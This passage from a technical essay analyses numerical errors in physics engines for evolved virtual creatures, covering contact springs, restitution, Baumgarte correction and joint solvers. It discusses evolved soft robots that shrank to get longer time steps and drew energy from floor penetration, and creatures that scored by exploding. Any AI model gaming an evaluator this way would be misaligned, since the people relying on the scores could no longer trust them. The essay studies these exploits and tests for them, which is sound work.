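The products s(1 − s) and r(1 − r) never exceed ¼, so the gain is at most 1/(1 − a/4), an increase of 60% at a step of 0.01 s and 0.4% at 0.001 s. Halving the stiffness also halves *a*, but the ball then sinks deeper. Arnold's main objection to the method is that hard ground needs stiff springs, which in turn need small steps.

### Impulses and the coefficient of restitution

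An engine can avoid springs by changing the two bodies' velocities instantly with equal and opposite impulses. The coefficient of restitution, *e*, sets the size of the impulses. Under Newton's rule, the bodies separate at *e* times the speed at which they approached, measured at right angles to the surface. A 1 kg ball that lands at 1 m/s with *e* = 0.8 leaves at 0.8 m/s and keeps 64% of its energy. The calculation does not use the time step, so the result does not depend on where the impact falls between steps.

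Resting contacts are harder to simulate. Suppose a body lies still on the ground and the engine uses Taylor and Massey's 0.05 s time step. Gravity gives the body a downward speed of 0.49 m/s. If the engine then treats this as a collision with e = 0.8, the body moves up at 0.39 m/s and rises 2 cm in one step. The next hop reaches almost 5 cm. Engines therefore usually ignore restitution below a threshold speed.

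According to Arnold, a block on a ramp may also creep downhill despite friction when an impulse-based engine holds it up with many tiny collisions. Brian Mirtich and John Canny, who developed the method, made these collisions fully elastic to stop the creeping.

Sims's published engine used impulses for fast collisions and penalty springs for slow ones, so a resting limb would not hop in this way. Before applying either, the engine shortened the time step if a new overlap exceeded a set tolerance. This would have removed most of the error in the table above, because the ball's 9 mm overlap would have triggered a shorter step. It is not known whether the engine already shortened steps this way when the jumpers evolved.

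### Friction in a slanting impact

With friction, Newton's rule can create energy even when *e* is below 1. The standard example is a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, whose free end strikes a flat surface at an angle. The engineer Thomas Kane showed in 1984 that textbook rules could leave it with more energy than it had before the impact. An evolved creature's jointed leg hitting the ground is much the same mechanism.

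A single falling rod can show how a collision returns more energy than it receives. The rod has a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, and it falls at a 45° tilt without spinning. It moves down at 1 m/s and sideways at 0.2 m/s, so that its lower end slides toward the spot beneath the rod's centre. Its kinetic energy is 0.52 J. The coefficient of restitution, e, is 0.8, and the friction coefficient is 0.5.

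In 1904 the mathematician E. T. Whittaker proposed the textbook friction rule, that the sideways impulse equals the friction coefficient times the upward impulse. Given the rod's mass and shape, each 1 N·s of upward impulse, with 0.5 N·s of friction, changes the upward speed of its lower end by 3.25 m/s and the sideways speed by 2.75 m/s. To leave the ground at 0.8 m/s, the end needs a change of 1.8 m/s, and so an upward impulse of 0.554 N·s. This also changes its sideways speed by 1.52 m/s, so the end goes from sliding at 0.2 m/s one way to sliding at 1.32 m/s the other way. The rod leaves the collision spinning, with 0.62 J of kinetic energy, 19% more than it had before.

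The mistake is in the direction of the friction. The upward push on the lower end makes the rod rotate, and the rotation soon reverses the slide. Real friction would reverse too and keep opposing the motion. Whittaker's rule fixes the friction's direction at the start, so for most of the impact the simulated friction pushes the end the way it is already sliding, which adds energy. When the friction reverses with the slide, the rod leaves with 0.42 J and the gain disappears.

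*Resolving Kane's Puzzle in Oblique Collisions of Rigid Bodies* (2025) traces the paradox to Whittaker's rule and lists five researchers who tried to modify the rule from 1986 onward. *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems* (2021) traces it to the combination of friction with Newton's restitution rule, and adds that the rule attributed to Poisson, which compares impulses during the impact instead of speeds, can also increase the energy.

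The rod supports both diagnoses. Correcting the friction removes the gain at e = 0.8. At e = 1, the contact should return exactly the energy it absorbs, but with the corrected friction, the upward force absorbs 0.231 J while it stops the rod's lower end and returns 0.286 J, or 24% more, while it drives the end back up. Friction removes slightly more than the surplus here, so the total energy still falls, but Newton's rule does not guarantee that it will.

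The mechanical engineer William Stronge addressed this by defining restitution through energy. His coefficient is the square root of the ratio of elastic energy released to elastic energy stored during the contact. With a coefficient of 0.8, the contact returns 64% of the stored energy regardless of friction. In the rod example, the lower end then leaves at 0.72 m/s instead of 0.80 m/s.

Newton's, Poisson's and Stronge's definitions of the coefficient of restitution agree when there is no friction or when the impact passes straight through the centres of mass. According to Arnold, only Stronge's is always consistent with energy conservation in slanting impacts with friction. He used it for his own creatures, although it takes more computation. His program divides each impact into small increments of impulse, follows the direction of sliding through them, and adds up the work until the contact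 has returned the fraction of absorbed energy set by the coefficient.

An object can rebound from a surface with more perpendicular speed than it had on approach without any error in the physics engine. In the simulations of *The anomalous behavior of coefficient of normal restitution in the oblique impact*, an elastic disk struck an elastic wall, and at steep enough slants Newton's coefficient, the ratio of these two speeds, exceeded 1. The model followed equations that conserve energy, so the extra speed must have come from the disk's sideways motion. A collision has created energy only if the total, including the energy of sideways motion, spin and vibration, is higher afterward.

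### Pushing overlapping bodies apart

The third method handles contact in the constraint solver, which controls only the velocities of touching bodies and so would leave any existing overlap in place. Baumgarte stabilization removes the overlap by requiring the bodies to separate at a speed proportional to its depth.

To remove a share β of an overlap *d* within one step, the body must move a distance βd in a time *h*. The required speed is

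v = βd/h

When two bodies overlap by d = 1 cm and the time step is h = 1/60 s, correcting a fraction β = 0.2 of the overlap per step gives a separation speed of 0.12 m/s, and β = 0.8 gives 0.48 m/s. A body that was at rest gains 0.007 J or 0.115 J of kinetic energy per kilogram without any work from an actuator.

A contact can push but not pull. At the next step the overlap is smaller, so the required speed is lower, but the solver has no way to slow a body that already moves away faster than required. Without gravity, the body keeps its 0.12 or 0.48 m/s. (At a joint the solver can pull, so it slows the parts again as the gap closes.)

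On the ground, gravity does part of this braking, slowing the body by 0.163 m/s in each step of 1/60 s. With β = 0.2, the required speed falls by only 0.024 m/s in the first step, so gravity can keep the body in contact, and the body rises gently to the surface. With β = 0.8, the required speed falls by 0.384 m/s, more than gravity can remove, so the body leaves the ground and hops about 6 mm above it. Gravity does not press together two limbs of the same creature that overlap side by side, so they spring apart at the full speed.

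Even the gentle correction adds energy. Lifting a 1 kg body by 1 cm takes 0.098 J, much more than the 0.007 J of kinetic energy that β = 0.2 supplies. A creature that could sink into the ground repeatedly would gain this energy each time it was lifted, and the small soft robots of Cheney and colleagues moved in a similar way.

For ordinary impacts, a smaller time step does not make the error worse, even though *h* is in the formula's denominator. A body that arrives at speed *u* sinks at most *uh* before the engine detects the contact, so the push-out speed is at most βu. The correction then acts like a hidden coefficient of restitution of up to β. If the engine adds the push-out speed to the ordinary restitution speed, the total can exceed the arrival speed. With e = 0.9 and β = 0.2, a ball could leave at 1.1 times its arrival speed, with 21% more energy. An engine that uses the larger of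 the two speeds instead of their sum avoids this.

The limit of βu does not hold when an overlap has some other cause, such as a genome that describes a body whose parts overlap from the start, or a muscle that forces one limb into another. In these cases, a smaller time step makes the parts separate faster. If two parts overlap by 5 cm and β = 0.2, they separate at 0.2 m/s with a step of 0.05 s, but at 2 m/s with a step of 0.005 s. Before each test, Sims ran a short simulation to push overlapping parts apart and discarded creatures whose parts still overlapped.

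Taylor and Massey list MathEngine, the engine they used, as combining a constraint solver with Baumgarte stabilization, so their creatures were subject to push-out speeds of this kind. At their step of 0.05 s, with β = 0.2, an overlap of 1 cm would give only 0.04 m/s. Throwing a creature by this route alone would take a deep overlap or a large β.

### Several contacts at once

A creature usually touches the ground at more than one point. Arnold's creatures had up to about twenty contacts at a time, and an impulse at one contact changes the velocities at all the others.

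Suppose a square pole 1 m high and 10 cm wide, with a mass of 1 kg, lands upright at 1 m/s on the four corners of its base. With zero restitution, it should stop without bouncing. Because the pole is narrow, stopping one corner alone would take an impulse of 0.94 N·s, almost the 1 N·s needed to stop the whole pole. If the engine calculates each corner's impulse separately from the velocities before the impact and then applies all four, they add up to 3.78 N·s, and the pole shoots up at 2.8 m/s with nearly eight times the kinetic energy it had before the impact.

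The same faulty calculation happens to give exactly the right answer for a cube. An impulse that stops one corner also makes the cube spin, so it needs to be only a quarter as large as it would if the cube couldn't spin. A programmer who tested the code on cubes would see no error, but evolution could produce tall, thin bodies for which the error is large.

Engines avoid this by solving the contacts together. Many do so by correcting one contact at a time, recalculating the velocities after each impulse, and repeating until the corrections become small. At each step, Arnold's program chose the contact where the bodies were accelerating into each other most strongly. It ran in real time for creatures with up to about twenty degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), but occasionally looped forever because correcting one contact worsened another.

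Exact solutions are not always available either. The computer graphics researcher David Baraff showed that a group of rigid bodies with friction may have no valid contact forces, or several sets of them that lead to different motions. Deciding whether exactly one set exists is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

With enough friction, an upward impulse on a jointed creature's foot can make the foot accelerate into the ground. Mirtich and Canny never encountered this problem with single rigid bodies, but it happened often with Arnold's jointed creatures. He first applied an extra impulse to remove the sliding velocity, then did his usual calculation. Arnold describes this solution as somewhat arbitrary and justifies it by how the result looks. Evolved creatures can get into positions in which the programmer never tested such a patch.

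### Remedies and their side effects

Contact damping adds a force that opposes the relative motion of the bodies while they overlap. In the ball example, a damper of 30 N·s/m makes every impact lose energy. The ball leaves at between 0.57 and 0.86 m/s, depending on the timing, while exact mechanics would give about 0.7 m/s. Damping also removes bounce that a creature might have used legitimately. As the bodies separate, the damping force can exceed the spring force and pull them back, so the engine must set the contact force to zero whenever it would pull them together. Too strong a damper reverses the velocity at each step, for the same reason as water drag on a small part.

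Separate position correction moves overlapping bodies apart without changing their velocities, so removing the 1 cm overlap does not give the body a speed of 0.12 or 0.48 m/s. The body still rises and gains 0.098 J of potential energy per kilogram. Moving one part can also stretch a spring at a joint. A 1 cm stretch from rest length stores 0.03 J in a spring with a stiffness of 600 N/m. On a sloping contact, the correction also shifts the body sideways, and friction does not resist a movement that has no velocity. A creature could in principle travel this way while its recorded speed stayed at zero.

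A cap on the push-out speed limits how much energy deep overlaps add. With a cap of 0.1 m/s, the 5 cm overlap that would have thrown two parts apart at 2 m/s takes half a second to close. Meanwhile the creature's limbs are inside each other, which may be useful, for instance by making its body more compact than its parts should allow. Each step adds at most a little energy, but a creature can still build up energy by overlapping its parts repeatedly.

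Continuous collision detection calculates when two bodies will first touch within a step, so that the engine can stop them at the surface. The ball that started 1 mm above the ground would stop after 1 ms instead of sinking 9 mm into it. The calculation takes computing time, especially for spinning bodies. Some engines also drop the remainder of the step after the impact, so the ball would lose 9 ms of motion. The method does not help with parts that overlap from the start, and it is of little use with penalty springs, which need an overlap to produce any force.

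A smaller time step helps with springs and late detection, but it does not fix a wrong contact direction at a corner. It also does not fix Kane's pendulum, because neither Newton's rule nor Whittaker's rule includes the time step. If the patch to Sims's jumpers had only shortened the time step, the bug might well have remained.

### Contact settings in current engines

Current engines offer most of these remedies, but often as options. ODE's default correction is one fifth, the same as β = 0.2 in the example above. Users can cap the correcting speed, which is unlimited by default. They can also let bodies sink a small distance into each other before the correction begins, which keeps resting contacts from forming and breaking at every step. PhysX has a cap on each body's separation speed, and Bullet can correct positions separately from velocities. Both have continuous collision detection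 for fast bodies.

MuJoCo has no coefficient of restitution. Its contacts behave like damped springs, and the user sets their time constant and damping ratio, which default to 0.02 s and 1. At a ratio of 1, the spring returns to rest as fast as possible without overshooting. With the defaults, a body lying 1 cm deep in the ground would rise at up to about 0.18 m/s, and gravity would hold it in contact as it slowed. From deeper than about 3 cm, gravity would not slow the body in time, and it would leave the ground. A lower damping ratio makes contacts bounce. MuJoCo also keeps the time constant to at least two time steps, unless the user turns this safeguard off. This prevents the kind of under-resolved contact that gave the ball its extra 38%.

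In Newton, contact behaviour varies with the solver. XPBD belongs to a family of methods that first move bodies to permitted positions, then calculate velocities from the distance moved. In the simplest version, removing a 1 cm overlap in a step of 1/60 s leaves the body moving at 0.6 m/s, as Baumgarte stabilization would with β = 1. Practical versions include extra steps to remove this velocity. A reader who knows only which engine was used to evolve virtual creatures therefore knows little about its contacts, which depend on the solver, the time step, the stiffness or correction factor, the damping and any cap on the separation speed.

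## Small bodies that made their own simulation coarser

Taylor and Massey gave all their creatures the same time step. Nick Cheney evolved soft robots at Cornell University in a simulator where the time step depended on the robot's body, and robots evolved bodies that made the step longer.

Cheney's robots are made of soft cubes called voxels, or cells. Some cells are muscles that swell and shrink in a fixed rhythm, and the others are passive tissue, either soft or stiff. The genome determines which positions in a grid hold cells and what each cell is made of, so the number of cells can also evolve.

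Lehman and colleagues, who include Cheney and three of his collaborators, report that the simulator saved computing time by estimating how coarsely it could simulate each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. Robots with fewer cells therefore got longer steps, and over the generations the bodies shrank to a few cells. During these long steps, the lowest cells could move into the ground before the engine detected the contact. The engine then pushed them out with an upward force, which supplied energy that no muscle had produced. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

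The account gives no cell counts, step lengths or speeds, and it does not explain the drift. An upward push alone would make a robot hop on the spot. The simulator's friction rule may explain how the hopping turned into travel. A cell grips the floor until the sideways force on it exceeds a fixed multiple of the force pressing it down. A cell deep in the floor presses down with many times its weight and grips hard, while a cell in the air does not grip. If the body is lopsided, the upward push also tips it, so it can swing forward during one part of each vibration and hold its place during the other.

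### How the simulator estimated a stable step

The simulator is VoxCAD, and its physics engine is called Voxelyze. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes the engine. Each cell is a point with mass and rotational inertia, and elastic beams connect neighbouring cells. The engine uses semi-implicit Euler integration, which means it calculates all the forces, updates each cell's momentum and then moves the cell with the new momentum. Hiller and Lipson rejected Runge-Kutta because its predictive steps do not suit huge numbers of cells or friction that alternates between sticking and sliding.

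To find the longest safe step, the engine treats every bond between two cells as a spring with a mass on it. If *k* is the stiffness of the bond and *m* the mass of the lighter cell, then

ω = √(k/m) and h < 1/(2πω)

where the engine uses the highest ω of any bond in the body. For a cubic cell, *k* is the elastic modulus of the material times the cell's edge length. A 1 cm cell with a modulus of 10 million pascals has a *k* of 100,000 N/m. If its mass is 1 kg, ω is 316 per second and the limit is 0.50 ms.

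Later experiments seem to have simulated cells of one cubic centimetre with a mass of 1 kg, which is about fifty times the density of gold. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues, 2019) used cells of this size and stiffness with a time step of 0.000453 s. The paper does not state their mass, but the step equals nine tenths of the limit for a 1 kg cell, to three digits. The real silicone cells had a mass of 1.2 g. Heavier simulated cells vibrate more slowly, so they permit longer steps.

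This formula does not include the number of cells, although Lehman and colleagues say that the step shrank as the number grew. Cheney may have used a modified version of the simulator, or the 2018 account may simplify a rule that depended on the body in some other way. The number of cells would have been a reasonable basis for estimating a stable step, because large bodies are less stable. With the damping that Hiller and Lipson put into every bond, their equations keep two connected cells stable up to a step of about 0.73/ω. That is nearly five times the limit in the interior of a large solid block, where each cell has six neighbours and the limit is about 0.15/ω. Both figures ignore the rotation of the cells.

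Contact with the ground can be inaccurate even when the bonds are stable. Hiller and Lipson made the floor under each cell as stiff as the cell itself, so that the engine would not need shorter steps. They accepted that this "allows significant floor penetration in some cases" and judged the resulting behaviour qualitatively right. At the published step limit, a cell that bounces on such a floor without damping gains less than 1% of its energy. The simulations of the vibrating robots probably used steps several times longer than this limit.

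The published rule also considers only the bonds between cells and leaves out the spring between a cell and the floor. For a bond between two materials, the engine uses a composite stiffness that is never more than twice that of the softer one. If a robot stands on a single cell that is 100 times as stiff as the soft cells around it, the time step suits the soft bonds. But the floor spring under the foot is as stiff as the foot, and an undamped impact could return up to 47% more energy than it received. A robot could reach this state without losing any cells.

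### How far a cell sinks in one step

Take the 1 kg cell with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, landing at 0.3 m/s just as a step begins. The depth it reaches before the engine registers the contact is its speed times the step length:

| Step | Depth after one step | Energy in the floor spring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ms | 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.12 mm | 0.0007 J |
| 4 ms | 0.3 × 0.004 = 1.2 mm | 0.072 J |

The cell arrives with 0.045 J of energy. With the short step, the spring has absorbed hardly any energy when it begins to act, so the cell bounces almost as it should. With the long step, the cell is by then deeper than the 0.95 mm at which a real spring would have stopped it, and the spring holds 1.6 times the cell's arrival energy. Ignoring gravity during the contact, the cell leaves at 0.372 m/s with 54% more energy than it arrived with, and it hops 7 mm high instead of 4.6 mm.

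The 4 ms step is eight times the published limit but below 2/ω (6.3 ms here), so the simulation would not visibly blow up. The gain depends on when in the step the cell lands, as with the ball in the previous section.

Course notes from the University of Illinois describe the same fault for a ball on a rippled slope. With a suitable time step, the ball moves back and forth across a valley until friction stops it. With a longer time step, the correction applied when the ball sinks into the ground makes it jump further each time.

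### What each repair does

Cheney and his collaborators increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the step calculation to reduce ground penetration. Lehman and colleagues do not give the new values or say how much each change contributed.

Damping can remove energy after the cell has entered the ground, but strong damping is a reliable repair only if the time step is short. At a step of 0.4 ms, a damper with 30% of the critical strength (the least that stops a spring from overshooting) would remove about 80% of the cell's energy. At 4 ms, the same damper makes the fault worse. The engine calculates the damping force from the cell's arrival speed and applies it for the whole step, so the cell leaves at 0.41 m/s with 85% more energy than it had on arrival. At this step, a damper with 10% of the critical strength would remove 24%.

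A larger minimum size excludes the bodies that got the longest time steps. It also makes the robots heavier, so the floor's push affects them less. If four of the 1 kg cells move as one on a single foot, the most energy an undamped impact can add at a 4 ms step falls from 67% to 11%. However, selection would still favour the smallest permitted body, unless its step is already short enough that it gains no energy from penetrating the floor.

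Changing how the time step is calculated addresses the cause, because cells sink too little during a short step to gain much energy from the push. But if the new calculation still depended on the number of cells, small bodies would have kept some of their advantage.

### A numerical setting under selection

In Cheney's simulator, a mutation that removed a cell changed not only the robot's movement but also how accurately the engine computed it. Both effects changed the distance used as the fitness score, so a robot could score higher by walking better or by making the simulation less accurate. The same applies to any numerical setting that the engine derives from the genome, such as a contact stiffness that depends on the material or a collision tolerance that scales with body size. If some values of the setting produce larger errors in the creature's favour, selection acts on the setting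 as well as the body.

A fixed time step stops creatures from making their simulation coarser in this way, because no mutation can change the step. Errors remain, and a genome can still produce a body that is too stiff or too fast for the chosen step. But a researcher can test a fixed step against the worst permitted body, whereas a variable step needs testing against every permitted body.

Sims's published engine also varied its step, but it used the estimated error in the motion, so a creature that exploited such errors got shorter steps. Cheney's simulator chose its step based on the robot's body, so a robot could vibrate violently and still keep its long step. Error control only bounds the error in each step, so small errors can still add up, and sudden contacts can make the error estimate unreliable.

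### The Jitter gait

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013), the main published paper on these robots, does not mention the exploit. The team bred 30 robots for 1,000 generations and repeated this 35 times under each set of conditions. Each robot could usually have up to 10 × 10 × 10 cells and was scored on how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. The team sorted the results by gait. One gait, the Jitter, resembles that of the vibrating robots: the robot pushes itself forward by bouncing its back section up and down.

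Some of the evidence fits the exploit. The Jitter gait evolved only when the researchers penalized robots for their cells, their muscle cells or the connections between cells. The penalty for cells rewarded small bodies. A robot with 400 of the 1,000 possible cells kept 60% of its distance score, and one with 100 cells kept 90%. If the old step rule was still in force, small robots would also have gained longer time steps.

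The shape of the Jitters suggests that they did not gain energy this way. Cheney and colleagues describe them as long, often with a large back section, while the robots in the 2018 account had only a few cells. Jitters also often consisted mainly of one muscle material. According to the paper, all the muscle in a single-material body swells and shrinks together, so only simple gaits such as jumping or bouncing are possible. Most Jitters probably bounced without exploiting the error, though a description of body shape is not enough to be sure.

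The rhythm of the muscles would help show whether they alone could make a body jump. If a column of ten 1 cm cells swells and shrinks by 20% in volume, its length changes by about 6 mm. At 4 Hz, its centre of mass accelerates at no more than about 1 m/s², a tenth of gravity, so the muscles alone would not lift it off the ground. At 40 Hz, the acceleration is a hundred times greater and the column jumps easily. Later studies have used both rates. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) uses 4 Hz for its robots. *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021), which takes its physical settings from Cheney and colleagues, runs its two-dimensional robots for ten cycles in 0.25 s, or 40 Hz.

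Vibration alone doesn't prove that a robot exploited a simulation error. Even at the slow rate, a robot could bounce by resonance, building up its movement over several cycles. Hiller and Lipson note that a whole structure remains "quite underdamped" even when each bond is critically damped, and their demonstration robots use resonance to kick a ball and to walk.

Switching off the muscles in the middle of a test would identify some robots that gain energy from the physics engine. Without muscle power, damping makes a bounce die away, so a robot that keeps bouncing must be getting energy from the engine. A robot that stops may also have been gaining energy this way, if the gain depended on its muscles timing the landings. Another test is to shorten the time step while keeping the body and muscle rhythm the same. Resonance depends on the robot's stiffness and mass, so a resonant bounce should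 keep almost the same frequency and height, whereas a vibration that depends on late contact detection should weaken or disappear.

Robert (2024), in *Simple ball drop, huge impact of time step*, gives an example of this second test. He dropped a ball from 2 m in the DEM-Engine simulator at five step lengths between 0.01 and 0.1 ms, and the results differed completely. In some runs, the ball rose above its starting height, which is impossible without an energy source. He also reported trouble at a very small step, so testing a single shorter step may not be enough, and the bouncing should stay the same over several step lengths.

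Anyone could run these tests on the Jitters, because Cheney and colleagues archived all their evolved robots with the source code and parameter settings. The code would also show which step rule the published runs used.

### Time steps in later soft-robot studies

Later researchers used different versions of the simulator. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017) introduced Evosoro, a Python package for evolving robots with Voxelyze. Evosoro contains several versions of the engine because merging the changes from different projects was too complicated. Readers therefore cannot tell from a paper that names only Voxelyze whether its engine includes Cheney's repairs. Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues state neither the time step nor a minimum body size.

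Some studies avoid the problem by fixing the number of cells. The robots in *How morphological development can guide evolution* fill a grid of 4 × 4 × 3 cells, and evolution changes the resting length and muscle timing of each cell. A rule that sets the time step from the number of cells would give all these robots the same step, though a rule based on stiffness and mass might not.

A 2019 study by Kriegman and colleagues simulated all 6,561 ways of filling a 2 × 2 × 2 grid with muscle, passive cells or nothing, with no minimum body size. Every design used the same time step and settled for 0.25 s before its muscles started. The team then built 108 of the designs in silicone and compared the movement of nine with the simulation. The two that travelled furthest, in simulation and in reality, had five cells each, but the real robots moved in the opposite direction to their simulated versions.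 Kriegman and colleagues suspect a difference in friction, which can make a simulation badly wrong without adding any energy.

*A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change* (2020) used Voxelyze to simulate a robot whose muscles expanded by a set distance at every time step, 0.3 mm in one direction. Halving the time step would therefore double the muscles' speed. The researchers tuned the expansion rates until the simulated and real robots behaved alike. Repeating such a test with a shorter time step requires reducing the expansion per step in proportion, or the muscles' speed will change along with the simulation's accuracy.

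Many recent studies use Evolution Gym, the benchmark by Bhatia and colleagues, which simulates every robot with the same time step, so a robot can't make its simulation coarser by losing cells. The robots are usually limited to 5 × 5 cells, as in *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026). Fast vibration is still a concern, and *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) let the controller change its commands only at every fifth step to limit high-frequency motion that might make the simulation unstable.

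## Joint solvers that do not converge

The springs between the cells of Cheney's soft robots are meant to stretch, but the creatures of Sims and of Taylor and Massey are made of rigid parts whose joints should never open. An engine can keep the joints closed in two ways.

### Joint angles or separate parts

Sims used reduced coordinates, in which the engine stores the position and orientation of one part and the angle of every joint, and calculates from these where the other parts are. A chain of five blocks with four hinges needs ten numbers, six for the first block and four for the angles. Joint angles cannot describe a creature whose arm has come off, so the joints stay closed even when the arithmetic is inaccurate. If Sims's early engine already worked this way, his twitching swimmers did not gain their energy from gaps at the joints.

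MathEngine and ODE store every part as a separate body. The five blocks have 30 velocity components, and each hinge adds five equations that the velocities must satisfy. The constraint solver looks for joint impulses that satisfy all 20 equations. According to Taylor and Massey, this approach can handle harder cases than Sims's, such as bodies whose limbs form a closed loop or touch the ground at many points. But errors in the solver's solution let the joints separate.

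### What ten sweeps leave behind

A direct solver solves all the equations together, with only rounding error. This takes a lot of computation when there are many joints and contacts, so engines often use an iterative solver. ODE has both. The usual iterative method, Gauss-Seidel, corrects one joint at a time by applying the impulse that makes its two parts move together. Many engines handle contacts the same way. The engine makes a set number of passes through all the joints, called sweeps, and accepts the remaining error.

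How much joint error is left depends on the masses. In a simple case, a light part of mass *m* sits between two heavy parts of mass *M*, and all three move along one line. Joint A connects the light part to the heavy part on its left, and joint B connects it to the one on its right. At first the two parts at A separate at a speed *e*, while the two parts at B move together.

1. The solver closes A. The light part does most of the moving, and its speed changes by e × M/(m + M). This opens B at the same speed.
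2. The solver closes B. The light part's speed changes by M/(m + M) times the error at B, which opens A again.

After one sweep, the error at A is therefore (M/(m + M))² times what it was. The same factor applies to every later sweep.

| Heavy mass / light mass | Error left after 10 sweeps | Sweeps needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about one millionth | 4 |
| 10 | 15% | 25 |
| 100 | 82% | 232 |

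A few mutations could produce a part 4.6 times smaller than its neighbours in every dimension, with about a hundredth of their mass. Such a part is hard for the solver to handle when it is a neck between a heavy head and a heavy trunk, but it causes little trouble as a foot at the end of a heavy leg, because closing a gap at the ankle hardly moves the leg.

Suppose *M* = 10 kg and *m* = 0.1 kg, and the left heavy part is moving away at 1 m/s while the other two parts are at rest. The joints should pull all three to a common speed of 0.50 m/s. After ten sweeps, the left part still moves at 0.91 m/s and the others at 0.09 m/s. With Taylor and Massey's time step of 0.05 s, joint A opens by 4.1 cm in one step.

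At the next step the engine uses Baumgarte stabilization to close the gap, as it does with overlapping bodies. If it corrects a fifth of the gap per step, the target closing speed is 0.16 m/s. But the ten sweeps again get only 18% of the way to this speed. The gap grows for six steps, to about 12 cm, before it starts to close.

### Why stopping early need not add energy

This creature comes apart in the middle but gains no energy. An impulse that makes two parts move together can only remove kinetic energy, as when two lumps of clay collide and stick. The solver therefore adds no energy, whichever sweep it stops after. In the example, the parts start with 5 J. Ten sweeps leave them with 4.2 J, while solving the joints exactly would leave 2.5 J.

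The gap correction adds energy because it sets parts in motion to close the gap. Here it adds less than 0.2 J, which later steps remove because a joint can pull as well as push.

A common shortcut, starting each step from the impulses of the previous one, is more dangerous. It saves sweeps because the old impulses are usually close to the right ones, but they are badly wrong just after a muscle switches off. Suppose a muscle pushes the two heavy parts apart with 100 N while the light part holds them together, so that nothing moves and the muscle does no work. Each joint carries an impulse of 5 N·s per step. When the muscle stops, the solver first applies the old impulses, which push the heavy parts toward each other and give them 2.5 J of kinetic energy. Ten sweeps remove only a third of this energy and barely reduce the stored impulses, which the solver applies again in the next step. Without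 gap correction, the parts have about 6 J after three steps, and then the motion dies away. If the solver corrects a fifth of the gap in each step, the joint keeps opening and closing for several seconds.

Reusing only part of the old impulses reduces the effect. No published account describes a creature that moved this way, and Taylor and Massey don't say whether MathEngine reused old impulses. Like Sims's self-striking jumpers, such a creature would also have to push against the ground or water to turn the energy into travel.

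### The creatures that exploded

The runs that Taylor and Massey published in 2001 produced convincing swimmers and crawlers. Other creatures moved with forces and velocities too great for the engine to resolve at the usual step of 0.05 s, although Taylor and Massey had tried various ways to limit the forces on the joints. Numerical errors built up until the creature "unrecoverably exploded". The constraint solver failed to converge, the integrator calculated wrong velocities, and the body parts seemed to blow apart in random directions. Taylor and Massey do not report how many creatures exploded or what they looked like beforehand.

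The failure may have had a different cause from the slow convergence in the heavy-light-heavy example. Taylor and Massey cite a 1996 paper by David Baraff for the type of solver in MathEngine, and that paper describes a direct method for joints. Their word "converge" suggests that the engine iterated somewhere, but they give no details.

Another explanation is that their actuators differed. Sims's muscles applied forces directly between parts, while Taylor and Massey's pulled each joint toward a desired angle, with a torque that increased with the joint's distance from that angle. Such an actuator acts as a spring, and it becomes unstable if it is too stiff for the limb and the time step. For example, a limb of 0.1 kg and 0.3 m might be hinged at one end to a heavy body and driven by an actuator that applies 10 N·m per radian of error. If the engine uses semi-implicit Euler and calculates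 the torque once per step, an error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) grows to 2.8 radians after three steps of 0.05 s, by which time the limb is swinging more than half a turn per step.

Capping the torque only partly solves the problem. A limit of 5 N·m is barely enough to hold a 1 kg, 1 m limb horizontal, but the same torque applied for one step spins a small limb up to 83 radians per second, turning it 4.2 radians within that step.

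Even a perfect solver cannot keep a joint closed at that speed. It computes the correct velocities for one instant, but the engine then moves the limb's centre in a straight line for the whole step instead of in a circle round the joint. The small limb's inner end finishes the step 79 cm from the joint, more than twice the limb's length. At 4 radians per second the gap would be 3 mm. For slow turning, the gap grows with the square of the angle turned per step, so a step five times shorter would reduce it to about 0.12 mm.

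Programmers using ODE saw similar failures in simulations that did not use evolution. In a mailing-list message about a robot simulator, Xu (2007) described a motor that kept driving a joint already past its limit. The engine pushed the joint back, the angle shook, and the robot eventually came apart. The simulation became stable once the controlling program stopped requesting out-of-range angles. A reply from Joschka B. (2007) quotes a test in which the program requested 90,000 degrees per second, which is five full turns between commands sent every 0.02 s. The robot stayed in one piece but flew. The two discussed a cap of 9,000 degrees per second, which is still half a turn per command.

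Taylor and Massey thought the problem would persist even with a better engine. They found a later MathEngine release, still in alpha, much more stable than the version they had used, but in their experience it and other engines, such as Havok, all had weaknesses in some situations. They wrote that evolutionary algorithms would "almost inevitably" encounter such weaknesses. Both worked for MathEngine's maker at the time of the project, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults. Their claim is narrower than that of Sims, who wrote that creatures would discover and exploit errors.

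### Leaks and explosions as ways to score

When a joint solver does not converge, the error can add a little energy at every stroke. If a swimmer would cover 5 m in a ten-second test without the error, and the added energy makes it a fifth faster, it covers 6 m. The extra metre counts under almost any measure of distance, and the creature's offspring will usually gain it too. The movement can look normal because the limbs stay attached and the speeds stay plausible.

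How much a creature gains by exploding depends on how the program measures distance. If five equal parts fly off at 20 m/s in random directions half a second before the test ends, each part travels 10 m. If the faulty impulses still come in equal and opposite pairs, the centre of mass does not jump, and a score based on it hardly changes. Taylor and Massey also tried scoring a creature by the body part that had moved least. Under that measure the 10 m counts, and the exploded creature beats one that swam normally.

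If the wrong velocities do not balance, the centre of mass flies off as well. For five random velocities of 20 m/s, it would typically move at about 9 m/s and cover 4.5 m in the half second. After an explosion in the first second of the test, it would cover around 80 m in the remaining time, unless drag stopped the parts. In Taylor and Massey's water, a rod that shot off lengthwise would have met no drag. This is why Taylor and Massey checked for explosions during each test and aborted any creature that had exploded. If the numbers overflow and the score is no longer a valid number, it may rank first or last, depending on how the program sorts.

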